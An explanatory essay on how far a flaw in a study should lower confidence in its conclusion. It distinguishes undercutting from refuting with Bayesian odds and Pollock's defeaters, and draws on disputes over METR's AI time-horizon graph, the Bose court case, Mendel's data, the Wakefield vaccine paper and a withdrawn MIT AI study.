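# Does a flawed study refute its conclusion or leave it unsupported? The burden of evidence in contested forecasts of AI progress

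## What can happen to a claim when the study behind it is challenged?

People who disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing often disagree about studies. One person cites a measurement, and another finds a fault in how the researchers made it. The fault removes some or all of the measurement's support for a conclusion, but it does not by itself show that the conclusion is false.

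METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, publishes a graph of the length of tasks that the best AI models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The best model's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Indian Express reported in *How do you measure an AI boom?* that AI researchers and Wall Street investors follow the graph closely. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticized the human timings used to make it. METR had recruited the engineers it timed mainly through its staff's contacts and paid them by the hour. Witkin called the resulting timings "awful" and concluded that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will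 soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One reader agreed with much of this but still thought the exact timings hardly mattered, because the growth looks exponential whatever the units. Witkin had anticipated that reply in his article, arguing that the errors might be larger for long tasks than for short ones, in which case true progress would be slower than the graph suggests. He gave reasons for thinking so but did not measure a slower rate.

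### Supported, unsupported and refuted claims

A claim is supported when we have sound evidence that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. It is unsupported when we have no such evidence, though it may still be true. It is refuted when we have evidence strong enough to show that it is false. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way at this moment is either even or odd. Nobody has evidence for either claim, so both are unsupported, yet one of them must be true.

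When a study is challenged, a claim about AI and its opposite can both be left unsupported. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours. That was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months before, and progress seemed to be speeding up. But METR's confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the test results, ran from 5 hours to 66, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Five hours is less than the estimate for GPT-5.2, and 66 hours is eleven times that estimate. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the speed-up of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. The evidence therefore supported neither the claim that progress sped up in early 2026 nor the claim that it did not.

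A critic can undercut the evidence for a claim or give a reason to think the claim is false. Undercutting, a term from the theory of knowledge, means showing that evidence does not bear on a claim as people thought, without giving a reason to think the claim false. Witkin's complaint that METR had only around three timings per task undercuts the evidence, since so few timings make an average unreliable without making it too high or too low. His complaint about hourly pay goes further and counts against METR's particular time horizons, because people paid by the hour have a reason to work slowly, and if they did, those time horizons are too long.

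A critic can also bring evidence against the claim. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used records from November 2026 and earlier of how AI models perform on everyday research work at OpenAI and Google. He calculated that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) imply tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Even if METR had timed its engineers flawlessly, Naam's figures would count against the claim that AI can handle real research tasks as long as the benchmark estimates suggest.

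If a critic undercuts the only evidence for a claim, the claim becomes unsupported. If other sound evidence remains, the claim is still supported, but less strongly. Logicians class the step from "this argument is bad" to "its conclusion is false" as a fallacy because, as the reference site Fallacy Files puts it in *Bad Reasons Fallacy*, "It's always possible to give a bad argument for a true statement". Critics can also undercut evidence against a claim. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. Someone who showed that his allowance was far too small would weaken his case against long time horizons, but would still need a separate argument that time horizons on real work are long.

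### Prior probability, odds and likelihood ratio

Three labels are too coarse for most disputes, because evidence can be weak or strong and a flaw can undermine it slightly or completely. Probabilities can express these differences in degree.

The prior probability of a claim is how probable it was before the evidence under discussion came in. In a town where it rains on one night in five, the prior probability that it rained last night is 20%. Odds express the same thing as the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so here they are 20% / 80% = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again: 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2.

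She looks out and sees that the street is wet. In her experience the street is wet on 90% of mornings after rain and on 10% of mornings after a dry night, because pipes leak and people wash their cars. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, then takes a simple form:

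new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and the probability of rain is 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%. Counting nights gives the same answer. Out of 100 nights, it rains on 20, and the street is wet on 18 of those. It doesn't rain on the other 80, but the street is wet on 8 of them. So it rained on 18 of the 26 nights when the street was wet.

A neighbour mentions that a cleaning truck hosed down the whole street at dawn, as it does on certain days whatever the weather. The street would therefore be wet with or without rain. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1, which means the wet street is no longer evidence either way. The odds of rain return to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The neighbour has undercut the evidence, so the woman would be wrong to keep believing in rain at 69% or to decide that the night must have been dry.

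To refute the claim, she needs evidence against rain. Suppose she has a rain gauge that is empty after 98% of dry nights and, because it sometimes leaks, after 2% of rainy ones. If she finds it empty, the likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this gives 1 to 196, a probability of about 0.5%. Most people would then call the claim refuted, although no rule sets the threshold.

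Learning about the truck returned the probability to the prior, which could have been any value. In a town where it rains on four nights in five, the same news would have left the woman at 80%. Two people can therefore accept the same criticism of a study and still disagree about its conclusion without either reasoning badly. Their priors differ because a prior includes everything else a person knows about the matter.

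The likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent of one another, given the truth or falsity of the claim. A wet street and a wet car parked on it do not count as two independent pieces of evidence if one truck may have sprayed both. The same problem arose when some readers defended METR's graph by pointing to a similar pattern in time horizons from other fields of work. A commenter at Transformer, which published the criticism, apparently Witkin himself, objected that those other measurements share many of the same faults and that annotators had guessed many of the human times. To the extent that this is right, the extra measurements add less evidence than their number suggests.

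### How a forecast differs from an ordinary finding

Researchers can check an ordinary finding directly. METR's original paper gave o3, an OpenAI model, a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes, and anyone who doubts the figure can time new people on the same tasks and run the model again. METR also forecast that in under a decade, AI agents will independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that now take humans days or weeks. Until that happens or the decade runs out, all the evidence for or against the forecast is indirect.

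The indirect evidence is mostly trends, models and expert judgement. A trend is a series of past measurements that someone extends into the future, as METR did. A model is a set of numerical assumptions about what drives progress, which the forecaster uses to calculate a date. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used one for its timeline. Expert judgement is what informed people say they expect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* collected some of it in November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote that the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, seemed likely to come in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers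 of people, or the government would be overthrown. Most people who worry about such risks put them a few years away, according to the magazine, and outsiders dispute many of their premises.

Each kind of evidence can fail in its own way. An accurately measured trend can stop. A model with correct arithmetic can still rest on one wrong assumption. An expert's warning supports a forecast only to the extent that the expert would have been less likely to give it if the forecast were false, and unprecedented events have no track record from which to estimate that.

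The three are also connected. Mother Jones traced much of the new alarm to one METR report, dated 5 November 2026, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was already going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. If ten experts became more worried after reading the same report, a flaw in it affects all ten opinions.

### Four claims about AI progress

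In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania quotes one of his critics, who argued that several measures of AI show rapid exponential growth and that "Extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines." (Timelines are estimates of how soon AI will reach some decisive level.) This argument depends on four claims: that AI is improving, that it is improving at a certain rate, that the rate will continue, and that AI will have a given effect by a given date. Each claim after the first needs additional evidence.

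To show that AI is improving, one need only show that newer models do better than older ones, and plenty of evidence for this does not depend on METR's timings. The research organisation Epoch AI lists scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, that rise from 35% for a model of July 2023 to 87% for one of July 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents' success on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from an estimated 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The reply at Transformer conceded that AI is improving at software engineering and added that hardly anyone still doubted it. Naam's contrary evidence does not undermine the broader claim that AI is improving, since he draws on OpenAI's records himself.

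The rate is more exposed to measurement errors, but only to those that affect tasks of some lengths more than others. Suppose the best time horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, doubling every four months. If every human timing is twice as long as it should be, the true rise is from half an hour to four hours, and the doubling time is still four months. But if only the timings of the long tasks are twice as long as they should be, the true rise is from one hour to four, and the doubling time is six months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder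 tasks to stronger engineers, which would make the error uneven, but the reanalysis did not test for this.

A steady doubling time also need not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

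Even a perfect measurement of the past rate would not show whether the rate will continue. Moore's Law, the regular growth in the number of components on a computer chip, held for more than 50 years, so a long exponential run is possible. Whether this one will last depends on its causes, and Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's graph does not reveal them. He suspects that much of the recent gain came from attaching conventional software tools to the models. This objection weakens only the extrapolation, not the past measurements. Naam again offers evidence against the extrapolation. He estimates that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

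A forecast that AI will have some effect on the world by a given date must also link progress on test tasks to progress in the work that would produce the effect. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and it warned that other work may not have sped up in the same way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's graph with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

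The same evidence can also support two claims to different degrees. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the report on Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow, since a shortage of computing power might still hold progress back.

Suppose, using invented figures for the four claims, that someone is 99% sure AI is improving. If it is, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the published rate is about right. If the rate is right, she gives it a 50% chance of continuing for three more years, and if it continues, she sees a 40% chance of some particular effect by then. Multiplying these gives the whole forecast a probability of about 16%. If a critic persuades her to cut the 80% to 40%, the forecast falls to about 8%, but she is still 99% sure that AI is improving. The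 forecast also falls to about 8% if a critic doesn't dispute the rate but persuades her that test results are weak evidence about real work, and she cuts the 40% to 20%. These are her probabilities for the whole forecast, not for the effect itself, which could still happen in another way, for instance if AI progressed at a different rate from the published one.

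## Does a flaw in a study show that its conclusion is false?

Someone who has found a serious flaw in a study may go on to reason like this:

1. If the study is sound, its conclusion is true.
2. The study is not sound.
3. Therefore, its conclusion is false.

The third line does not follow from the first two, because the first line covers only sound studies and leaves open whether an unsound study's conclusion is true. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent, because the second line denies the "if" part (the antecedent) of the first. The same reasoning would conclude from "if Rex is a dog, Rex is a mammal" and "Rex is not a dog" that Rex is not a mammal, although Rex may be a cat.

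The reasoning would be valid if the first line read "The conclusion is true only if the study is sound". But the facts rarely depend on how well researchers investigate them. Pea plants inherit seed colour in the same way whether or not anybody counts the seeds properly. Reasoning in the opposite direction is also valid. If a sound study guarantees a true conclusion, and we know from elsewhere that the conclusion is false, then the study was not sound, even if nobody has found the flaw yet. Real studies at best make their conclusions probable, but adding "probably" to the first line doesn't repair the argument.

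This mistake is usually called the argument from fallacy. Fallacy Files' *Fallacy Fallacy* also lists the names *argumentum ad logicam* and fallacist's fallacy, and uses them only when the rejected argument contains a recognised logical fallacy. Rejecting a conclusion as false because the argument for it is bad in some other way commits the broader bad reasons fallacy. The broader name fits most disputes about studies, since biased samples and too few timings are faults of measurement rather than logic.

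An invalid argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Fermat's last theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The theorem is true, but mathematicians took over three centuries to prove it, and many invalid proofs were put forward before then. Andrew Wiles finally proved it, though his first proof was also invalid.

Rejecting a claim after its arguments have failed is sometimes justified. Fallacy Files allows that we may reasonably reject an improbable claim, at least provisionally, if nobody has produced adequate evidence for it. We then reject the claim because its prior probability is low, and the failed arguments have not changed that probability.

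### Pollock's two kinds of defeater

An argument from a study also differs from a mathematical proof in that new information can make its conclusion unreasonable even if every premise remains true. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, a term H. L. A. Hart introduced in the philosophy of law in 1948, and they call the new information a defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits John Pollock with distinguishing two kinds of defeaters, rebutting and undercutting.

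Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the example of a man who has seen a number of swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then he sees a black one in Australia. He must give up his conclusion, though he still has every reason to believe that the earlier swans were white. The black swan is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false.

A rebutting defeater can also be much weaker than that. Suppose that, instead of seeing a black swan, the man hears from Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white. Herbert could be wrong, but his word is still a reason to doubt that all swans are white. It therefore rebuts the claim in Pollock's sense, but doesn't refute it as a black swan would.

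Simon, whom the man regards as very reliable, then tells him, "Don't believe Herbert. He is incompetent." The man has no reason to doubt that Herbert said what he said, and Simon has told him nothing about the colour of swans, but the man can no longer rely on Herbert. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater because it undermines the inference from "Herbert says so" to "it is so". As Pollock points out, an incompetent Herbert might still be right by accident.

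After hearing Simon, the man may go back to believing that all swans are white, because of the white swans he saw before he met Herbert. An onlooker could easily think that discrediting an expert had proved the opposite of what the expert said. But if the man had never seen a swan, Simon's remark would have left him with no view. So when people change their minds after a study is discredited, it is worth asking what other evidence they are going back to.

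Rebutting and undercutting also differ in whether the attack works both ways. In another of Pollock's examples, you are in a windowless room when Jones comes in and tells you that it is raining. Smith then comes in and tells you that it isn't. If you think they are equally reliable, each report is a reason to reject the other, and you should hold no belief about the rain until you know more. If you then learned that Smith had not been outside all day, you could disregard his report and believe Jones. Jones's report, however, gives you no reason to think Smith's was badly founded, except by suggesting that Smith was wrong.

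### The dispute over undercutting

Most philosophers who work on knowledge accept the distinction, but they disagree about how undercutting works. Pollock and Joseph Cruz proposed in 1999 that when one belief is a reason for another, an undercutter is a reason to doubt that the first would be true only if the second were. More simply, it is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't guarantee the conclusion in the circumstances.

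Scott Sturgeon objected with the case of a milk taster, which McGrath (2021) retells with slight changes in *Undercutting Defeat*. The taster thinks she judges milk by taste alone, but she judges it by smell. A batch smells fine to her, so she concludes that it hasn't spoiled. Then someone falsely tells her that she is hallucinating the smell. By Pollock's definition she now has an undercutter, because she has a reason to think that the smell is no guarantee of good milk. Sturgeon says her conclusion is still justified, because she thinks smell played no part in her judgment. If she had known that she was relying on smell, the news would have undercut her belief. Sturgeon infers that a belief is undercut only if you think both that a source is untrustworthy and that your belief rests on it.

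Albert Casullo replied by comparing undercutting with rebutting. If a woman has equally strong evidence for and against a claim, Sturgeon does not require her to believe that the two are equally strong before the second can cancel the first. Casullo sees no reason why undercutting should be different. McGrath agrees that rebutting requires no beliefs about one's own evidence, partly because young children and animals may be unable to form them. On undercutting, he takes up Juan Comesaña's objection that the notion was meant to describe an attack on the link between a belief and its actual ground, whereas Sturgeon's condition concerns only the ground that a person thinks she has. McGrath therefore classes what Sturgeon describes as a third kind of defeat, called higher-order defeat, which consists of a reason to think that one's belief rests on something unreliable.

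McGrath concedes part of Sturgeon's case. He thinks Pollock's account has trouble with beliefs that we don't infer from other beliefs, such as those we form simply by looking or smelling, but he defends roughly the original account for beliefs that we do infer. Someone who reads a study's result and draws a conclusion about the world is making an inference, so McGrath's defense of Pollock applies to disputes about studies.

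The milk taster still has a counterpart in these disputes. Imagine a programmer who says she expects rapid AI progress because of METR's graph, but who really expects it because the AI tools she uses at work have improved a great deal. She would expect it even if she had never seen the graph. A critic who discredits the graph has not refuted her real evidence, though he may well have made her less confident in it. We therefore need to know what a belief is based on before we can decide how a flaw in a study affects it.

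Erhan Demircioglu's *On the Very Idea of Undercutting Defeat* (2021) challenges the usual account of a standard example. You see some books that look red and conclude that there are red books in the room. A friend then tells you that red light is shining on them. Philosophers usually say that the friend's remark destroys the support that the books' appearance gave your belief. Demircioglu argues that this makes no sense, because if the support is gone, there is nothing to defeat, and if it is still there, the remark hasn't destroyed it.

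One obvious answer is that the look supported the belief until you learned about the light. Demircioglu replies that you might have seen the books and heard about the light at the same moment. He also argues that whether one fact supports another can't depend on who knows what, so learning about the light can't change whether the look supports the belief. Another answer is that the friend's remark is only evidence that the look doesn't support the belief. Demircioglu replies that if the look does support it, the remark is misleading evidence, and your evidence as a whole still supports the belief. He concludes that nobody has yet given an adequate account of undercutting.

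His argument assumes that support is a relation between two things, a piece of evidence and a claim. One way around it is to include a third, everything else you take as known. The fact that the books look red makes it more probable that they are red if you know only that they are in an ordinary room, but not if you also know that the light is red, because white books would then look red too. Both statements can be true for everybody at all times. Learning about the light doesn't change either statement, but it makes the second the one that applies to you. The likelihood ratio works the same way, since it always depends on what else you know.

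The practical point doesn't depend on whether this answer succeeds. Demircioglu himself says the friend's remark is no evidence that the books aren't red, and he does not challenge the idea of rebutting defeat. Sturgeon, Casullo and McGrath disagree about what mental states a person must have for undercutting to occur. None of them suggests that a reason to distrust a source is by itself a reason to believe the opposite.

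### Disbelieved testimony in court

Courts need a rule for the same situation because judges and juries often disbelieve witnesses. In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), the US Supreme Court applied such a rule to a review of loudspeakers. *Consumer Reports* had written in 1970 that individual instruments heard through the Bose 901 system "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union. The trial judge found the sentence false because the listeners had heard the sound move back and forth along the wall between the two speakers. Under the law that the judge applied, Bose also had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher knew the sentence was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

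The main witness was Arnold Seligson, the engineer who had supervised the test. He testified that by "about the room" he had meant along the wall. The judge didn't believe him. He reasoned that Seligson was an intelligent man who knew what he had heard and what the words meant, so Seligson must have realised the sentence was wrong when he wrote it. Bose won, and a second judge set the damages at about $115,000.

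An appeals court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that a court may simply disregard testimony it does not believe, but that discredited testimony is normally "not considered a sufficient basis for drawing a contrary conclusion". Seligson's testimony could therefore neither help Consumers Union nor prove Bose's case. The Court also offered another explanation for the testimony, that Seligson had chosen the wrong words and later refused to admit the mistake when Bose's lawyers confronted him with it. An honest mistake in 1970 could have led to the same unconvincing testimony as a lie.

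The U.S. Supreme Court found that Bose had not met its burden of proving Seligson dishonest, but it did not find that he had been honest. The words "normally" and "sufficient" allow for cases in which a lie counts as some evidence against the liar. Three justices dissented, mainly over the majority's decision to let appeal judges reassess what a writer had known. Justice Rehnquist thought that the trial judge, who had watched Seligson testify, was better placed to do that.

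### Reversed stupidity

Eliezer Yudkowsky's December 2007 blog post *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* is the best-known statement of this point in the rationality community, a network of people who discuss how to reason better, largely on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky points out that it does not get dark when the greatest fool in the world says the sun is shining, and that 2 + 2 = 4 even though Stalin believed it. Even the best idea attracts some bad advocates, so defeating them proves nothing about the idea.

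The slogan rests on the argument that it is hard to be reliably wrong. Someone who answers true-or-false questions by tossing a coin gets about half of them right, as LessWrong's page on the slogan points out. To get nearly all of them wrong, he would have to know the answers and give the opposite ones. Foolish people and careless researchers don't have that knowledge. A badly run study is more like the coin than like a device that always gives the wrong answer, so we can't learn the truth by reversing its result.

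Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a Cato Institute article, using flying saucers as his example. Many people believe in them for embarrassing reasons. That would be evidence against the existence of aliens only if such believers were less common in a world with aliens than in one without them, for instance because the aliens suppressed flying-saucer cults. Otherwise, the believers and their bad reasons are what he calls "not-evidence".

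A reply on LessWrong, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, accepted this but thought he had put it too strongly. It imagines two Mormon archaeologists, one who claims to have found evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and another who claims to have found evidence that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. The claims sound equally unlikely. But Mormons have a religious motive for believing the first, so a Mormon archaeologist might well make it without good evidence. Nobody has a known motive for making the second, so it deserves more attention. If we then learned that many Mormons also believed the second claim on religious grounds, we would rightly lose interest in it. Bad reasons can thus lower our confidence in a claim by showing that people would make it whether or not it was true. But on this account they can only remove the support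 that the testimony had added, so they never push a claim below its prior probability. A commenter objected that a pathological liar's word could do so, which is one of a few exceptions.

### Three studies that fell

The distinction is easiest to test on cases where we know what happened afterwards. In 1866 Gregor Mendel published the results of his experiments with peas. He crossed yellow-seeded with green-seeded plants, and the hybrids produced 6,022 yellow seeds and 2,001 green ones, very close to three to one. He explained the ratio by supposing that each plant carries two factors for seed colour and passes on one of them at random. A seed is green only if it receives the green factor from both the pollen and the egg, which happens a quarter of the time.

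The statistician Ronald Fisher re-examined Mendel's figures in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936) and found them closer to the predicted ratios than would be expected by chance. He calculated that honest counts from the experiments taken together would fit the predictions so closely only about seven times in 100,000.

One set of figures looked especially suspicious. Mendel's theory predicted that two thirds of the plants showing a dominant trait (the one that prevails when a plant carries both factors) would be hybrids. To test this, he grew ten offspring from each plant and classed the plant as a hybrid if any of them lacked the trait. But each offspring of a hybrid has a 3/4 chance of showing the trait, so all ten will show it in (3/4)¹⁰, or about 5.6%, of cases. Among 600 plants, Mendel should therefore have missed about 22 of the expected 400 hybrids and counted about 378.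 He reported 399, close to the 400 he would have expected if he had overlooked this problem. Fisher thought that someone had adjusted the data, perhaps an assistant who knew what Mendel hoped to find. Scholars still argue about whether anyone cheated.

If Mendel's data had been the only evidence for his laws, Fisher's paper would have left the laws with little support. But others had repeated the work long before Fisher's paper. Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns each reported the same pattern in 1900, and in 1909 Arthur Darbishire published a count of about 145,000 pea seeds, of which almost exactly a quarter were green. Biologists later found exceptions, such as genes that lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together, but the laws held. Fisher never doubted them, and he had to assume they were true to calculate that Mendel should have found about 378 hybrids.

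The success of Mendel's laws does not show that his data were honest either. To argue that it does would be to commit a variant of the same fallacy, which Fallacy Files also discusses, in which someone infers that an argument is good because its conclusion is true.

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, most of whom had autism. The parents of eight linked the first symptoms to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The paper had no comparison group. Most British children received the vaccine in their second year, around the age when parents often first notice autism, so some parents would have noticed autism after the vaccination even if the vaccine was harmless. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved a link, but he publicly called for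 doctors to stop using the combined vaccine.

Ten of the paper's authors withdrew its interpretation in 2004, after the journalist Brian Deer had reported that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers were funding Wakefield. In January 2010 Britain's General Medical Council found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper the following month. In 2011 Deer reported in the *BMJ* that the published descriptions of the children did not match their medical records. All this removed what little support the paper had given to the claim that the vaccine causes autism, but it did not show that the claim was false. Dishonest researchers can still reach true conclusions, and a parent in 2010 who knew only of the retraction would have had no new evidence that the vaccine was safe.

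That evidence came from a different kind of study, which followed large groups of children and compared those who had received the vaccine with those who had not. One of the largest was *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019) by Anders Hviid and colleagues. They used Danish national registers to follow 657,461 children born from 1999 to 2010, about 95% of whom received the vaccine. Doctors diagnosed autism in 6,517 of the children. After adjustment for differences such as age and sex, the rate of diagnosis among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. These figures are compatible with anything from a 15% lower rate to a 2% higher one, but not with the large increase that many parents feared. Hviid and his colleagues also found no increased risk after vaccination among children who might be especially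 vulnerable, such as those with an autistic brother or sister. No study can rule out a tiny effect, or one confined to a few children. But if any claim of this kind can be refuted, the claim that the vaccine is an important cause of autism has been refuted.

These results would stand even if Wakefield's paper had been completely honest. Strong evidence against its claim also existed well before the paper was retracted. In 2002, eight years before the retraction, Kreesten Madsen and colleagues published a Danish study of 537,303 children that also found no increase in autism among vaccinated children.

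The third case is incomplete. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He reported that a large American company had given its 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials, team by team in random order. He said scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Prominent economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely. It seemed to be the best evidence yet that AI could speed up research in a real laboratory.

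In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion. Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university by then. MIT did not publish its review's findings, citing student privacy.

The paper combined two claims. The first is that scientists at a particular company discovered 44% more materials after they received a particular AI tool. This claim is about the experiment itself, so it is false if the experiment never took place, though MIT did not go so far as to say that publicly. The second is that AI tools can speed up the discovery of materials. MIT's announcement contained no measurement of this, so the claim is as open as it would have been if Toner-Rodgers had never written about it. The 44% figure has lost its support, but the scandal is not evidence that AI doesn't help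 scientists. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to run an experiment like the one the paper described.

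## How far should confidence fall when a study is discredited?

MIT announced that it had no confidence in Toner-Rodgers's data. Critics can seldom go that far. More often they show that a sample was small or a measurement doubtful, and readers conclude that the study is probably worthless. How far their confidence in its conclusion should fall depends partly on what a worthless study would have found.

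### A model of an unreliable study

In 2002 the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, described an instrument that may or may not be working. If it works, it correctly detects whatever it tests for. If it doesn't, it gives a positive reading with a fixed probability whatever the facts are, like a weighted coin. We can treat a study as an instrument of this kind. Besides the prior, the calculation needs four probabilities:

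- r, the probability that the study is reliable
- s, the probability that a reliable study comes out positive if the claim is true
- f, the probability that a reliable study comes out positive if the claim is false
- a, the probability that an unreliable study comes out positive, whether or not the claim is true

If the claim is true, a positive result can come about in two ways. The study may be reliable and come out positive, which has a probability of r × s, or it may be unreliable and come out positive anyway, which has a probability of (1 − r) × a. The total is r·s + (1 − r)·a. If the claim is false, the same reasoning gives r·f + (1 − r)·a. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a positive result:

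likelihood ratio = [r·s + (1 − r)·a] / [r·f + (1 − r)·a]

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 30%, and a study then supports it. A reliable study would give a positive result 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. An unreliable study would give one 70% of the time in either case. (These figures are invented, but a high rate of positive results from unreliable studies is realistic where careless researchers hope for them.) If a reader is 90% sure that the study is reliable, the likelihood ratio is 0.88 / 0.16 = 5.5. This raises the odds from 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, to about 2.36, which makes the claim 70% probable. If a critic then persuades her that the study is only 30% likely to be reliable, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.76 / 0.52, or about 1.46, and the claim's probability falls to 39%. If the critic convinces her that the study is certainly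 unreliable, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.7 = 1, and the probability returns to 30%.

| Probability that the study is reliable | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 79% |
| 90% | 5.5 | 70% |
| 50% | 2 | 46% |
| 30% | 1.46 | 39% |
| 0% | 1 | 30% |

When a study is discredited, confidence in its claim falls back to the prior but no further, because r cannot fall below zero. The first doubts about the study's reliability lower confidence the most. A completely reliable study would have raised confidence by 49 percentage points, and a 50% chance that the study is unreliable removes two thirds of that rise.

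The model assumes that the study's reliability is not, by itself, evidence for or against the claim. Bovens and Hartmann consider this plausible as long as our reasons for trusting the instrument are unrelated to the claim. The assumption holds for ordinary cases of undercutting, such as Simon's remark about Herbert in Pollock's example. People can disagree about whether a particular study deserves an r of zero, as they did about METR's graph.

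Two people who agree on r can still disagree about how much a criticism matters, because they expect different results from unreliable studies. If unreliable studies of this kind come out positive 70% of the time, a positive study with a 30% chance of being reliable leaves the claim at 39%. If they came out positive only 10% of the time, the same study would leave the claim at 59%, because a positive result would be stronger evidence that the study was reliable. Showing that the researchers would have got their result whether or not the claim was true should therefore lower confidence more than showing only that they were careless.

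In the formula, r is the probability that the study is reliable, judged without considering its result. In the example, a reliable study had only a 34% chance of coming out positive, because the claim was probably false to begin with, while an unreliable one had a 70% chance. The positive result therefore lowers the probability that the study is reliable from 90% to 81%. The formula already accounts for this drop, so a reader who lowers r because the result surprised her counts her surprise twice.

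### Arguments that may be unsound

A forecasting model usually gives a probability instead of a positive or negative result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied the same difficulty in reports on possible catastrophes. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Call the event X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

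P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is unsound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The catastrophe then has a probability of just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

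Suppose a forecasting model gives an 80% chance of some event by 2030. A reader thinks the model is 20% likely to be sound, and her other evidence supports a 10% chance of the event if it is not. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16 + 0.08, or 24%. If a critic then proved the model unsound, her forecast should fall to 10%. A second reader who trusts the model equally little, but would put the chance at 40% without it, gets 48%. When people trust a model this little, their forecasts depend mostly on what they would have believed without it. That belief is also the hardest part to put a number on. Ord and colleagues, writing about the safety of a particle accelerator, thought few people would dispute that we have very little idea what the figure should be.

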